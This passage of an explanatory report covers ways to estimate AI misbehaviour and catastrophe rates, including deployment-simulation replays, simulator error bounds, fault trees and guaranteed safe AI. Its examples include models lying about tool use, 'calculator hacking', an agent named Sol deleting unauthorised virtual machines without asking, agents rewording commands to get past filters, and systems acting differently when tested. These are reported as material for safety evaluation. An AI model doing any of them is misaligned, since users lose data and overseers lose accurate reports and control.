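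The method's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools. The real rate more than tripled, and anyone who had relied on the old rate would have missed the increase. The worst failure was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The method predicted that the rate would fall, but it rose, and the forecast was 21 times too low. Using the old rate as the forecast would have been about three times too low.

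Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across three releases. The correlation is high mostly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Fabricated facts were about 300 times as common as extremism with GPT-5.2 and about 70 times as common with GPT-5.4. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation with the actual rates of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. The size of the forecast error is more informative. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times bigger.

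The simulation seems most useful for predicting large changes. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of 11 cases, compared with only 3 of 9 when the change was smaller. A developer doesn't know beforehand how much a rate will change, so a predicted change could be real or an artefact of the simulation.

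### Two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from real use, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations after the release. The total error is then a product:

forecast / actual = (forecast / own replay) × (own replay / actual)

"Own replay" is the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 replays prefixes from its own deployment. The first factor measures the effect of using the older model's prefixes, since everything else stays the same. The second measures how faithfully the replay reproduces real use, including the tools the model calls. If one factor is too high and the other too low, they partly cancel.

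Most of the largest errors came from the replay. With a perfectly faithful replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's, a mismatch they have since fixed. This is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

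The small effect of the prefixes may not carry over to other releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were successive versions of the same chatbot, and people used them for much the same things. Williams and colleagues warn against treating the result as evidence about models with substantially new abilities. When a company first lets its agent delete storage volumes, it has no old prefixes in which users ask the agent to do so.

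Conversations also change without a new model. Misbehaviour rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to its standing instructions may explain some of this variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks it would have been better to use the most recent ones.

### Can outsiders do the same?

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the main study, because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who agreed to share them in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. They had three newer models each write a final reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The misbehavior rates estimated from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private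 data. In 64% of cases, the estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, even though no model was doing this when people wrote the original messages. But errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents and tools than for the rest. WildChat contains little work involving agents and tools. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

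Outside auditors usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its reply. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't easily detect the model's uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat conversations, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply was misaligned. Their ranking of 11 of these models almost matched the ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. They suggest that behaviour in ordinary conversations may help predict high-stakes behaviour, or that Petri's scores may largely reflect ordinary faults such as making up facts. If the second explanation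 is right, neither ranking may be much use for comparing catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models, although a second judge, also from OpenAI, gave nearly the same order.

### Use in later safety reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model family released in July, uses deployment simulation to compare the largest new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5. Both models replay the same kind of conversation, so any fault that affects them equally cancels out. The simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall by about 40%. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

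In the same report, OpenAI did not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Checking forecasts against real use distinguishes this method from an ordinary safety test, so skipping the check for the very next model is a significant gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report for an August update, has no section on deployment simulation. It describes a test with simulated users in which GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on self-harm than its predecessor, although OpenAI saw no such decline in trials with real users.

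OpenAI has also replayed the work of its employees' coding agents, using another model to imitate the tools. In these replays, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use. It later replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks with its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, which received roughly half as many serious flags as Sol.

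That comparison depends on the grader being equally good at spotting misbehaviour in both models. OpenAI's graders for misaligned behaviour read the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to infer Astra's behaviour from its reasoning. If a grader caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve without any change in behaviour. Nothing published shows a drop that large, but a count of flags alone can't rule it out.

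### Rare failures and real harm

Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it appears even once is about 10%. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has a higher detection threshold. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed that its audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times in 700,000 real conversations. A kind that occurs in about three in 100,000 conversations would appear about 20 times on average and almost always reach ten. The audit found nothing new, which is evidence only against new kinds at least that common. The team's best evidence that the audit works is that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but that is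 one fairly common behaviour.

Williams and colleagues suggest looking for rarer failures by oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the bias, as in importance sampling. OpenAI has also announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select the conversations most worth evaluating. Neither approach would help find a failure that none of the old conversations could trigger.

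The study also measures misbehaviour rather than harm, because each replay ends with the graded reply. Off-policy evaluation can use records of real losses, but its weights become unmanageable. A company could combine the two methods by replaying old tasks to find how often its new agent gives a bad command, then using old records to find how often such commands led to data loss. If the new agent shortens the backup period in one task out of 20, and one in 100 past cases of shortening it led to a loss, the estimate is one in 2,000, as before, but the calculation doesn't need a long product of weights.

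The calculation is reasonable only for commands that have already caused losses often enough to count, and only if the new agent shortens backup periods in the same circumstances as the old one. Even real records may not show how much damage a command did. In one internal case from the GPT-5.6 report, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files. According to the monitor's summary, Sol later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines may have been lost.

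## How much do errors in a simulator distort the estimate?

Old records are no help if a company's new agent takes actions that no earlier agent took. The company could instead build a simulator of its disks, staff and customers, let the agent work there, and count the simulated catastrophes. A simulator is a world model that the analyst uses by sampling from it. If p_sim is the catastrophe rate inside the simulator and p̂ is the share of simulated episodes that end in catastrophe, the error of the estimate is

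p̂ − p = (p̂ − p_sim) + (p_sim − p)

Running more episodes shrinks the sampling error, p̂ − p_sim, but does not change the model error, p_sim − p.

Suppose real engineers overlook one in 50 shortened backup periods, but simulated engineers overlook only one in 500. If every catastrophe begins with an overlooked change of this kind, the simulated rate is ten times too low. After 10,000 simulated catastrophes, the standard error is only 1% of the simulated rate, but the estimate is still ten times too low. Most of the largest errors in OpenAI's replay of chat records were also biases, which a larger sample would not have removed.

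### From one step to a whole episode

An analyst can bound model error by bounding the simulator's error at each step. The usual measure of error at a step is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the simulator gives a 2% chance that an engineer restores the backup period today and the true chance is 5%, the total variation for that step is at least 0.03.

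Suppose that, after any given history, the simulator's distribution for what happens next is within ε of the real one. The two distributions then share at least 1 − ε of their probability, so we can imagine drawing the simulated and real responses together in a way that makes them match with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as they match, the AI system sees the same history in both places and behaves the same way. The chance that the two episodes still match after T steps is therefore at least (1 − ε)^T. Two matching episodes have the same outcome, so

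|p_sim − p| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

*On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence* (Bian and Abate, 2017) proves this bound for any event that depends on T steps of a random process. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same idea of shared probability to bound errors in an AI system's predicted average score. Its worst case translates to a simulator in which the company's data are always safe, while in reality each step destroys them with probability ε. The simulated catastrophe rate is then zero and the real rate is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, so the error equals the bound.

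For a task of 100 steps and a catastrophe rate of one in a million, ε must be about one in 100 million to guarantee that the error in the estimate is no larger than the rate. Keeping that error below 10% of the rate requires an ε of one in a billion.

The bound also depends on a time limit. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) shows that without one, two systems with a small ε can have very different chances of ever reaching a given state. Expected harm is even more sensitive if damage can build up at every step, because an early mismatch affects every later step. By Lobel and Parr's formula, the error can then reach about εT²/2 times the largest harm per step. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time because of this kind of growth.

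Many errors in a simulator don't distort the estimate. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static mispredicts much of what the agent would see, but can still predict perfectly how well the agent will do. But to ignore such errors, the analyst has to know which details are irrelevant, and a detail that looks irrelevant, such as a server's old name, can turn out to stop the nightly backup job.

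*Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the bound that uses the average error over the situations an agent meets in the simulator, rather than the worst error anywhere. This requirement is more realistic because it allows the simulator to be badly wrong about situations that almost never arise. But if the target rate is one in a million, a situation that arises once in a million episodes is common enough to double it.

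### The cost of checking a simulator

An analyst can check a simulator by comparing its predictions with real episodes. Suppose it predicts a single result for each step, and every prediction is correct in a sample of n real steps. By the rule of three, the error rate per step is then below 3/n with about 95% confidence. The table shows how many correct predictions are needed to establish a given bound.

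| Error per step | Largest error in the catastrophe rate over 100 steps | Correct predictions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 300 million |

The 300 million steps in the last row make up three million episodes. If the agent completed three million real episodes without a catastrophe, the rule of three would put its catastrophe rate below one in a million without any simulator. In general, a target rate p requires an ε of p/T, which takes 3T/p steps to confirm, or 3/p episodes. Checking the simulator this way therefore takes as many real episodes as testing the agent directly. The real steps must also come from situations the new agent will encounter, so records of a more cautious agent may not be enough.

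Most useful simulators predict probabilities, which are harder to check. If a simulator predicts that an engineer has a 50% chance of noticing a mistake, measuring the true chance with a standard error of one in 100 million takes about 2.5 quadrillion observations.

The same calculation applies to driverless cars. A driving simulator that updates ten times a second takes 600 steps to cover a mile at 60 miles per hour. Its error would stay below the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles only if ε were below about one in 55 billion. Confirming this from correct predictions alone would take 275 million miles, the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for testing the cars themselves.

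Developers of driving simulators can avoid much of this burden because evidence carries over from one situation to another. The same laws of physics determine braking distances on every road, and recordings of ordinary traffic show how often people brake suddenly. The two highway studies described earlier used such recordings to model the surrounding traffic. One of them also used a real car on a test track, which avoids errors in modelling the car's brakes and steering, but not errors in modelling other drivers, who may react differently to a driverless car than to a human driver.

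Evidence can also carry over in the company's simulator. Suppose a catastrophe requires an engineer to overlook the shortened backup period, a disk to fail, and the second copy to be missing. If each has a probability of one in 100 given the ones before it, the catastrophe rate for such tasks is one in a million. About 10,000 trials of each step would measure its probability with a relative standard error of 10%, and together they would estimate the catastrophe rate with an error of about 17%. Direct sampling would take around 33 million episodes to reach the same error. But the 30,000 trials are enough only if the three probabilities stay the same wherever the new agent works, and if no other sequence of events leads to catastrophe.

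### Simulated tools that look real

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, such as commands that edit files, run programs or contact a server. If an unreleased model made these calls on live systems, it could cause the very damage that its developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, write the responses that the tools would have given. They used about 120,000 recorded episodes in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. They gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

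- the original episode, so that it could repeat the same result for the same call, including temporary failures
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated environment where it could actually run commands
- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other episodes
- read-only access to network services

To test the simulation's realism, the team showed a judge, also based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of an episode and two continuations, one real and one simulated. Without the extra help, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all four kinds of help, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The same model also showed similar rates of misaligned behaviour in the simulation and in real use. This is good evidence that the simulation can measure fairly common misbehaviour. The evidence would be stronger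 with an independent judge, because the team improved the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds.

Bian and Abate show how such a test relates to total variation. If a coin toss decides whether a judge sees a real or a simulated episode, the best possible judge is right with probability

1/2 + d/2

where d is the total variation between whole episodes. Seeing one of each, as in OpenAI's test, can only make the task easier. OpenAI's judge was right 50.5% of the time. Even for the best possible judge, this score would be compatible with a d of 0.01, which is 10,000 times a catastrophe rate of one in a million. A language model is probably a worse judge than that, so the true distance could be larger.

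Suppose the simulation is perfect except that it never produces a catastrophe, while one real episode in a million ends in one. The best possible judge would beat guessing by only 0.00005 percentage points when telling real episodes from simulated ones. Detecting that advantage from the judge's score would take about a trillion comparisons.

A simulated response may also look realistic but have the wrong consequences. If a real backup job would report success but save nothing, a simulated job that reports success looks realistic even if the simulator doesn't record that the backup is missing. Read-only access to a service shows what it contained before a command, but not what the command would have changed.

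### A model that passes every check and still loses

Checks on typical situations are less useful if a capable agent seeks out unusual ones. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) tested world models that language models had written as computer code. Each model described the rules of a game, and a planner (a program that looks ahead by trying out moves) used it to choose its moves. Before the planner could use it, the code had to predict every move correctly in about 40 games of random play.

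One of the games was a small version of chess with an extra rule that the player with more pieces won if a game reached the limit of 100 moves. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 has a 36% chance of missing it. Code without the rule then passes with a perfect score. Skilled players reach the limit much more often, though the paper's figures vary from 28% to about half of games.

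Under one game rule, being a piece ahead at the limit counts as a win. A planner whose model omitted this rule scored 40.4% against a planner whose model included it, counting draws as half a win. When both models included the rule, the score was 49.5%. The incomplete model was written by hand and was right about at least 98% of the positions that the planner visited. When a language model wrote the code from incomplete rules, 9 of 20 versions passed the check, and planners using those 9 scored 34.5%.

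A sample of 200 random games would miss the rule only 0.6% of the time. But if random play triggered a rule once in a million games, it would take three million games to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The language models also did not work out the missing rule even from 54 real examples of it. The check did fail once the sample included those examples, though, which would warn a developer that something was wrong.

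Choosing better test games helped more. In another game, which Aguilar Martín designed for the purpose, a wrong model passed all 8,156 checks from 2,000 random games, but every game played with it ended in a loss. Replacing one random game with one played by a trusted planner revealed four errors. A company could similarly test its simulator on the work of a capable agent, but it has no complete set of rules to compare the simulator with.

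The risk is greater if the developer also trains the agent in the simulator. Dann and colleagues explain that an agent in training tends to find and exploit even small errors that raise its score. If simulated disks never failed, for example, an agent could learn that backups were a waste of money, and it would then cause real losses that never appeared in the simulator.

They propose finding the agent whose real and simulated scores differ most, then correcting the simulator where it mispredicts what happens to that agent. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the most important situations by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. That can make a large difference to training, but an improvement of that size would still leave a simulator with an ε of one in 1,000 far from one in 100 million.

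### Correcting a simulator with real outcomes

An untrusted simulator can still make an estimate more precise if the analyst has real outcomes to correct it with. One way to do this is to use the simulator's prediction as a control variate, a second quantity whose average is known. Suppose the company knows the outcome Y of some real episodes and has a prediction f for each. It also knows the average prediction μ over all episodes, because predictions are cheap. The estimate is

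average of Y − b · (average of f − μ)

If the real episodes have unusually high predictions, their outcomes are probably too high as well, and the formula subtracts the excess. For any fixed b, this correction averages zero over repeated samples, so even a bad simulator cannot bias the result. With the best choice of b, the variance is multiplied by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. For example, a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to 19% of its original value.

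Doubly robust estimation combines predictions with off-policy evaluation. For tasks with a single decision, the analyst averages the following over the old system's records:

f_new + w · (Y − f_old)

Here f_old is the predicted harm from the recorded action, f_new is the predicted harm averaged over the actions the new system might take, and w is the weight from off-policy evaluation. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct. Correct weights make the correction cancel any prediction error on average, while correct predictions make Y − f_old average zero, so errors in the weights don't bias the estimate. Good predictions also reduce the variance, because the weights then multiply only small errors.

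Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for combining a small set of known outcomes with a large set of predictions. Suppose the company has followed up n episodes to find out what happened, and has only logs and predictions for another N. For an average, the prediction-powered estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) · Σ f(x̃ᵢ) − (1/n) · Σ [f(xᵢ) − Yᵢ]

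The first sum runs over the N episodes with unknown outcomes and the second over the n with known ones. The second average measures how much the predictions overstate the harm, and the formula subtracts it. The standard error is

√(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

The predictions can come from any model, as long as nobody fitted it to these episodes.

Suppose 2% of tasks lead to a minor loss of data, and the model predicts the outcome wrongly in 0.2% of tasks, with as many false alarms as misses. If the company follows up 10,000 tasks and has predictions for another million, the standard error of the estimated rate is 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.14 from the 10,000 outcomes alone. Without the predictions, the company would have to follow up nearly nine times as many tasks to get the same standard error.

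### When the real outcomes contain no catastrophe

The correction stops working for catastrophes when the followed-up episodes contain none. Every Yᵢ is then zero, and the prediction-powered estimate becomes

p̂ = (average prediction for the N episodes) − (average prediction for the n episodes)

Both sets come from the same distribution, so the two averages should be about equal, whatever the model predicts. The estimate is zero whether the model gives every episode a one-in-a-million or a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The formula gives a standard error of zero in both cases, because neither the predictions nor the observed outcomes vary.

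A different problem arises if the model predicts a definite catastrophe in a few episodes and none in the rest. Suppose it flags ten episodes out of ten million, but none of the 10,000 that the company followed up, and no catastrophe occurred in those 10,000. The predictions match the outcomes in the follow-up sample, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the model's own rate of one in a million. The 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 in a million. But if the true rate were ten in a million, the follow-up sample would still have a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe.

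Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the usual interval is valid as both samples grow without limit, but this gives little assurance when a sample is too small to contain the event. They also give intervals that hold for finite samples. However, any interval computed without assumptions about the model's errors has to allow for catastrophes that the model missed. A sample of 10,000 episodes with no catastrophes is compatible with up to three missed catastrophes per 10,000 episodes, the same bound that the company would have without a model.

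The other two methods have the same weakness. If no harm has been recorded, the best-fitting value of b is zero, so the control variate has no effect and the estimate is zero. Doubly robust estimation has no harm to compare its predictions with, so its correction uses only the predictions and the weights.

The company can still use the simulator to decide which episodes to investigate. It could examine all ten flagged episodes to find out whether they were catastrophes. To learn about the other 9,999,990, it would have to follow up a random sample, and finding no catastrophes in a sample of 10,000 would again leave an upper bound of three in 10,000.

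## How does model-based risk analysis produce a number?

A simulator must be run many times to estimate a catastrophe rate. In probabilistic risk assessment, the analyst instead lists the sequences of events that could end in catastrophe, estimates the probability of each event, and calculates the probability of catastrophe from these estimates. Engineers adopted the method during the Apollo space programme and later used it for nuclear power stations and chemical plants.

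### A fault tree and an event tree

A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards to its causes. Suppose the company wants to know how often its agent will delete a storage volume that it should have kept. The deletion goes through only if the agent issues a destructive command, an automatic filter fails to stop it, and the engineer who approves deletions fails to stop it too. All three have to happen, so the analyst joins them with an AND gate, which multiplies their probabilities.

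The command itself has two possible causes. The agent may misread the request, which happens in 8 tasks out of 1,000, or obey a malicious instruction hidden in a document, which happens in 2 out of 1,000. Either is enough, so they meet at an OR gate:

P(command) = 1 − (1 − 0.008) · (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.01

Each safeguard fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses, and a wrongful deletion goes through in one task in 100 million.

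An event tree works forward from the command to the damage, branching wherever an event could have more than one outcome. The last branch here is whether the company has a usable second copy, and one time in ten it doesn't. The table lists the probability of each ending per task, first with independent safeguards and then with safeguards that share a tenth of their failures.

| After the destructive command | Harm | Independent failures | A tenth of failures shared |
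|---|---|---|---|
| The filter stops it | None | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Only the engineer stops it | $100 | 10 in a million | 9 in a million |
| Neither stops it, but a second copy works | $1 million | 9 in a billion | 900 in a billion |
| Neither stops it, and there is no second copy | $2 billion | 1 in a billion | 100 in a billion |

Multiplying each harm by its probability and adding the results gives an expected harm of about $2 per task in the first case and $200 in the second.

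### Safeguards that fail together

The last column comes from a standard correction for common causes. If q is the failure rate of each safeguard and β is the share of failures that hit both at once, then

P(both fail) = βq + [(1 − β)q]²

With q = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the first term is one in 10,000 and the second is less than one in a million. The safeguards therefore fail together about 100 times as often as they would if independent, although each still fails once in 1,000 uses. A third safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help, because the first term would not change.

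The filter and the engineer could both fail from a common cause. If both rely on the agent's own summary of what a command does, one misleading summary would get past both. Dalrymple and colleagues use a fault tree to show how two independent components that each fail at a rate of 1/n can have a joint failure rate of 1/n². They suggest a possible example in which several AI models each look for malicious inputs. But models trained on much the same text may well miss the same inputs, just as programmers who worked separately made similar mistakes in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

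### What the calculation saves

Measuring the parts of the tree separately takes far fewer trials than counting catastrophes, as with the steps in the company's simulator. To measure each part with a relative standard error of 10%, the company needs about 100,000 staged commands for each safeguard, 10,000 ordinary tasks for the agent's commands and 900 recovery drills for the second copy. If the failures are independent, these 211,000 trials give the figure of one in a billion a relative standard error of 20%. Counting catastrophes would take 25 billion tasks to reach the same precision.

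The assumption that the safeguards fail independently needs separate evidence. If the company runs both safeguards on the same 100,000 staged commands, it should see about ten joint failures if a tenth of failures are shared, and probably none if failures are independent, so the test would detect a common cause of that size. But if there are no joint failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the joint failure rate of 3 in 100,000, which is 30 times the rate under independence. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes three million staged commands without a joint failure. That is far fewer than 25 billion tasks, but the result applies only if the staged commands resemble the ones the agent will really issue.

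### Applying the method to AI

The tree above treats the agent as a single part with a measured failure rate. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is hard to break the agent down further. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and combine their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network this way. An AI system may also find ways to fail that its designers never considered. The paper compares this to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

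This affects the safeguards too. If an agent trying to delete a volume kept rewording its command, and the filter missed each version with a probability of one in 1,000, the agent would have a 50% chance of getting past the filter within about 700 attempts. The measured failure rate, though correct for each attempt, would greatly understate the chance of failure over the whole task.

Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors go through a long list of an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and connections, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one they write scenarios and break them into steps, such as

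P(harm) = P(capability exists) · P(misuse | capability exists) · P(harm | misuse)

The assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, from more than one in ten to less than one in a trillion, instead of giving an exact probability. They also assign it one of six severity levels. A table converts the likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. If members of a team disagree, they compare their reasons, and the tool uses the highest estimate that remains after the discussion.

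Wide bands suit the quality of the evidence, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply their estimates for each step. If they know each of three estimates only to within a factor of ten, they know the product only to within a factor of 1,000. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding up the risks, so a system with a hundred dangerous scenarios can get the same level as a system with one. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over precision because they think a rough answer about the whole range of threats is more useful than a precise answer about the wrong threat. Their tool was a spreadsheet in early user testing when they described it.

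### How experts' guesses become dollars

At the organisation SaferAI, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, aim for an actual amount of harm per year. They developed their method on cyberattacks, where they calculate

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × P(success) × damage per success

For example, if 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, and each attempt has a 1% chance of causing $10 million of damage, the average harm is $20 million a year. If AI increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 50% and the damage per success by 20%, and doubles the chance of success, the average rises to $86 million. The harm more than quadruples, even though no single factor more than doubles, because the factors are multiplied together.

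The figures for a world without AI come mostly from historical rates and incident reports. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad figures, the team secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities it sent to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. The result is reassuring, but the test covered only one reviewer and three altered figures.

There are few records of the harm that AI has added, so Murray and colleagues ask experts to infer it from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. In a typical question, the experts estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to a language model would be to develop a certain piece of malware, given the hardest benchmark task the model can solve. They do this for tasks at about five levels of difficulty, first working alone, then discussing their answers and revising them. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest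 plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them.

One such risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also had a language model answer in the role of five cybersecurity experts. Its answers closely followed those of one of two human groups. When it estimated the effect of the same AI systems from two similar benchmarks, the results differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The language model's estimates were therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong.

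A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every factor and calculates the harm. In each run it takes all the values from one expert, so that a pessimist's estimates stay together instead of averaging out against an optimist's. This Monte Carlo method samples the experts' beliefs, so ten million runs would describe their uncertainty very precisely without adding any evidence about attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, uses the method to estimate how much AI increases the expected harm from cyberattacks and which factors account for the increase.

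Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average, not how bad the worst attacks could be, so the ranges probably underestimate the total if damage has a heavy tail. They also acknowledge that they didn't model the likelihood that more groups will attack once attacks succeed more often, and that they chose their scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring those with a history.

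The most important simplification is in the gates. An OR gate for several routes to the same event usually includes a leak term, λ, for routes that nobody has listed:

P(event) = 1 − (1 − λ) · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · …

Murray and colleagues set λ to zero for simplicity, but acknowledge that they haven't included every route. Leaving routes out matters little when the listed ones have probabilities of a few per cent. But if the listed routes add up to one in a billion, a leak of one in a million accounts for almost the whole risk, and we can't measure the leak by studying the listed routes.

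### Guarantees relative to a model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose guaranteed safe AI, an approach meant to ensure that any errors in such a calculation overestimate the risk. A verifier checks the AI system against a safety specification, using a world model that must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and overestimate the danger wherever there is uncertainty. Ideally, the specification should include risk limits that society has agreed on. The verifier may prove that the system meets the specification for all inputs, or it may only give an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

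Without knowing anything about common causes, an analyst can be sure that the two safeguards fail together no more often than one of them fails, which is once in 1,000 uses. Replacing the tree's one-in-a-million figure for joint failure with one in 1,000 gives a conservative bound of one in a million on the catastrophe rate. If the other figures are right, this bound holds however the failures are related, but it is a thousand times higher than the estimate that assumed independence.

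Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance:

- Testers may simply fail to find a serious fault. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.
- Someone could plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing it.
- An attacker may be better at finding dangerous inputs than the testers were.
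- Any test assumes that later inputs will resemble the tested ones. That assumption weakens over time, and fails altogether if a system can recognise the test and behave differently in it.

They think testing can support modest claims, such as that a car that has driven a million miles safely probably fails less than once per million miles. Even this is generous, because a million miles without a failure is weak evidence for such a rate.

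They use bridges to argue for theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They credit the improvement to a deeper understanding of engineering. Bridges are a good example of what a trusted model can do, but bridge builders had hundreds of collapses to learn from, and nobody wants to develop a theory of AI catastrophes by letting them happen.

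### The dispute over world models

Critics of the approach object that a proof is about symbols, and that most of the risk lies in how those symbols relate to the world. Engineers used a verification tool to check the software of the Mars lander *Perseverance* for bugs that could make it fail, but the tool proved nothing about the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of it.

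They also doubt that anyone can build the models needed to assess the most serious threats. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, a model would have to represent what the virus does in a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Supporters reply that this is the wrong question to ask about a model. A DNA synthesis machine could come with a proof that it can't make certain known pathogens, and that proof wouldn't require simulating bodies. A model can also be sound without being exact. For example, a proof can use a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Supporters cite a table-tennis robot as an example of good simplification, because it trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. The robot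 played well, but nobody had proved a limit on the simulation's error, so this is evidence that simplified models can be useful rather than that they can provide guarantees.

Another critic complains that supporters cite closed, well-understood systems to show that the approach is feasible, but cite general AI systems that talk to people to show that it is needed. A commenter who broadly agrees with the critic asks how anyone would produce a sound model of human psychology. Supporters answer that the approach was never meant for every threat, and that a guarantee over a short period can be enough if a simpler backup system is ready to take over.

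That answer is a large concession. In the backup example, a verifier could probably prove that no deletion happens without an engineer's approval. But it would be hard to prove that the engineer will judge correctly, and a capable agent might talk him into approving a deletion. The critics seem right about catastrophes that depend on what people decide, but their objections are much weaker where software alone can rule out the harm.

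### A change of course at ARIA

The British programme that funds this research has moved towards software. It had planned a competition to fund a team to develop specialised AI that could build and check world models, but cancelled it shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said this was because general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would have chosen no winner.

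By May 2026 the programme had a second plan and a new director. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has been moved from the cancelled work to open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Under the first plan, the programme had also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. She now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme focuses on making society more resilient. The tools were fully funded by then, some money for applications was still unspent, and the programme was due to end in late 2027.

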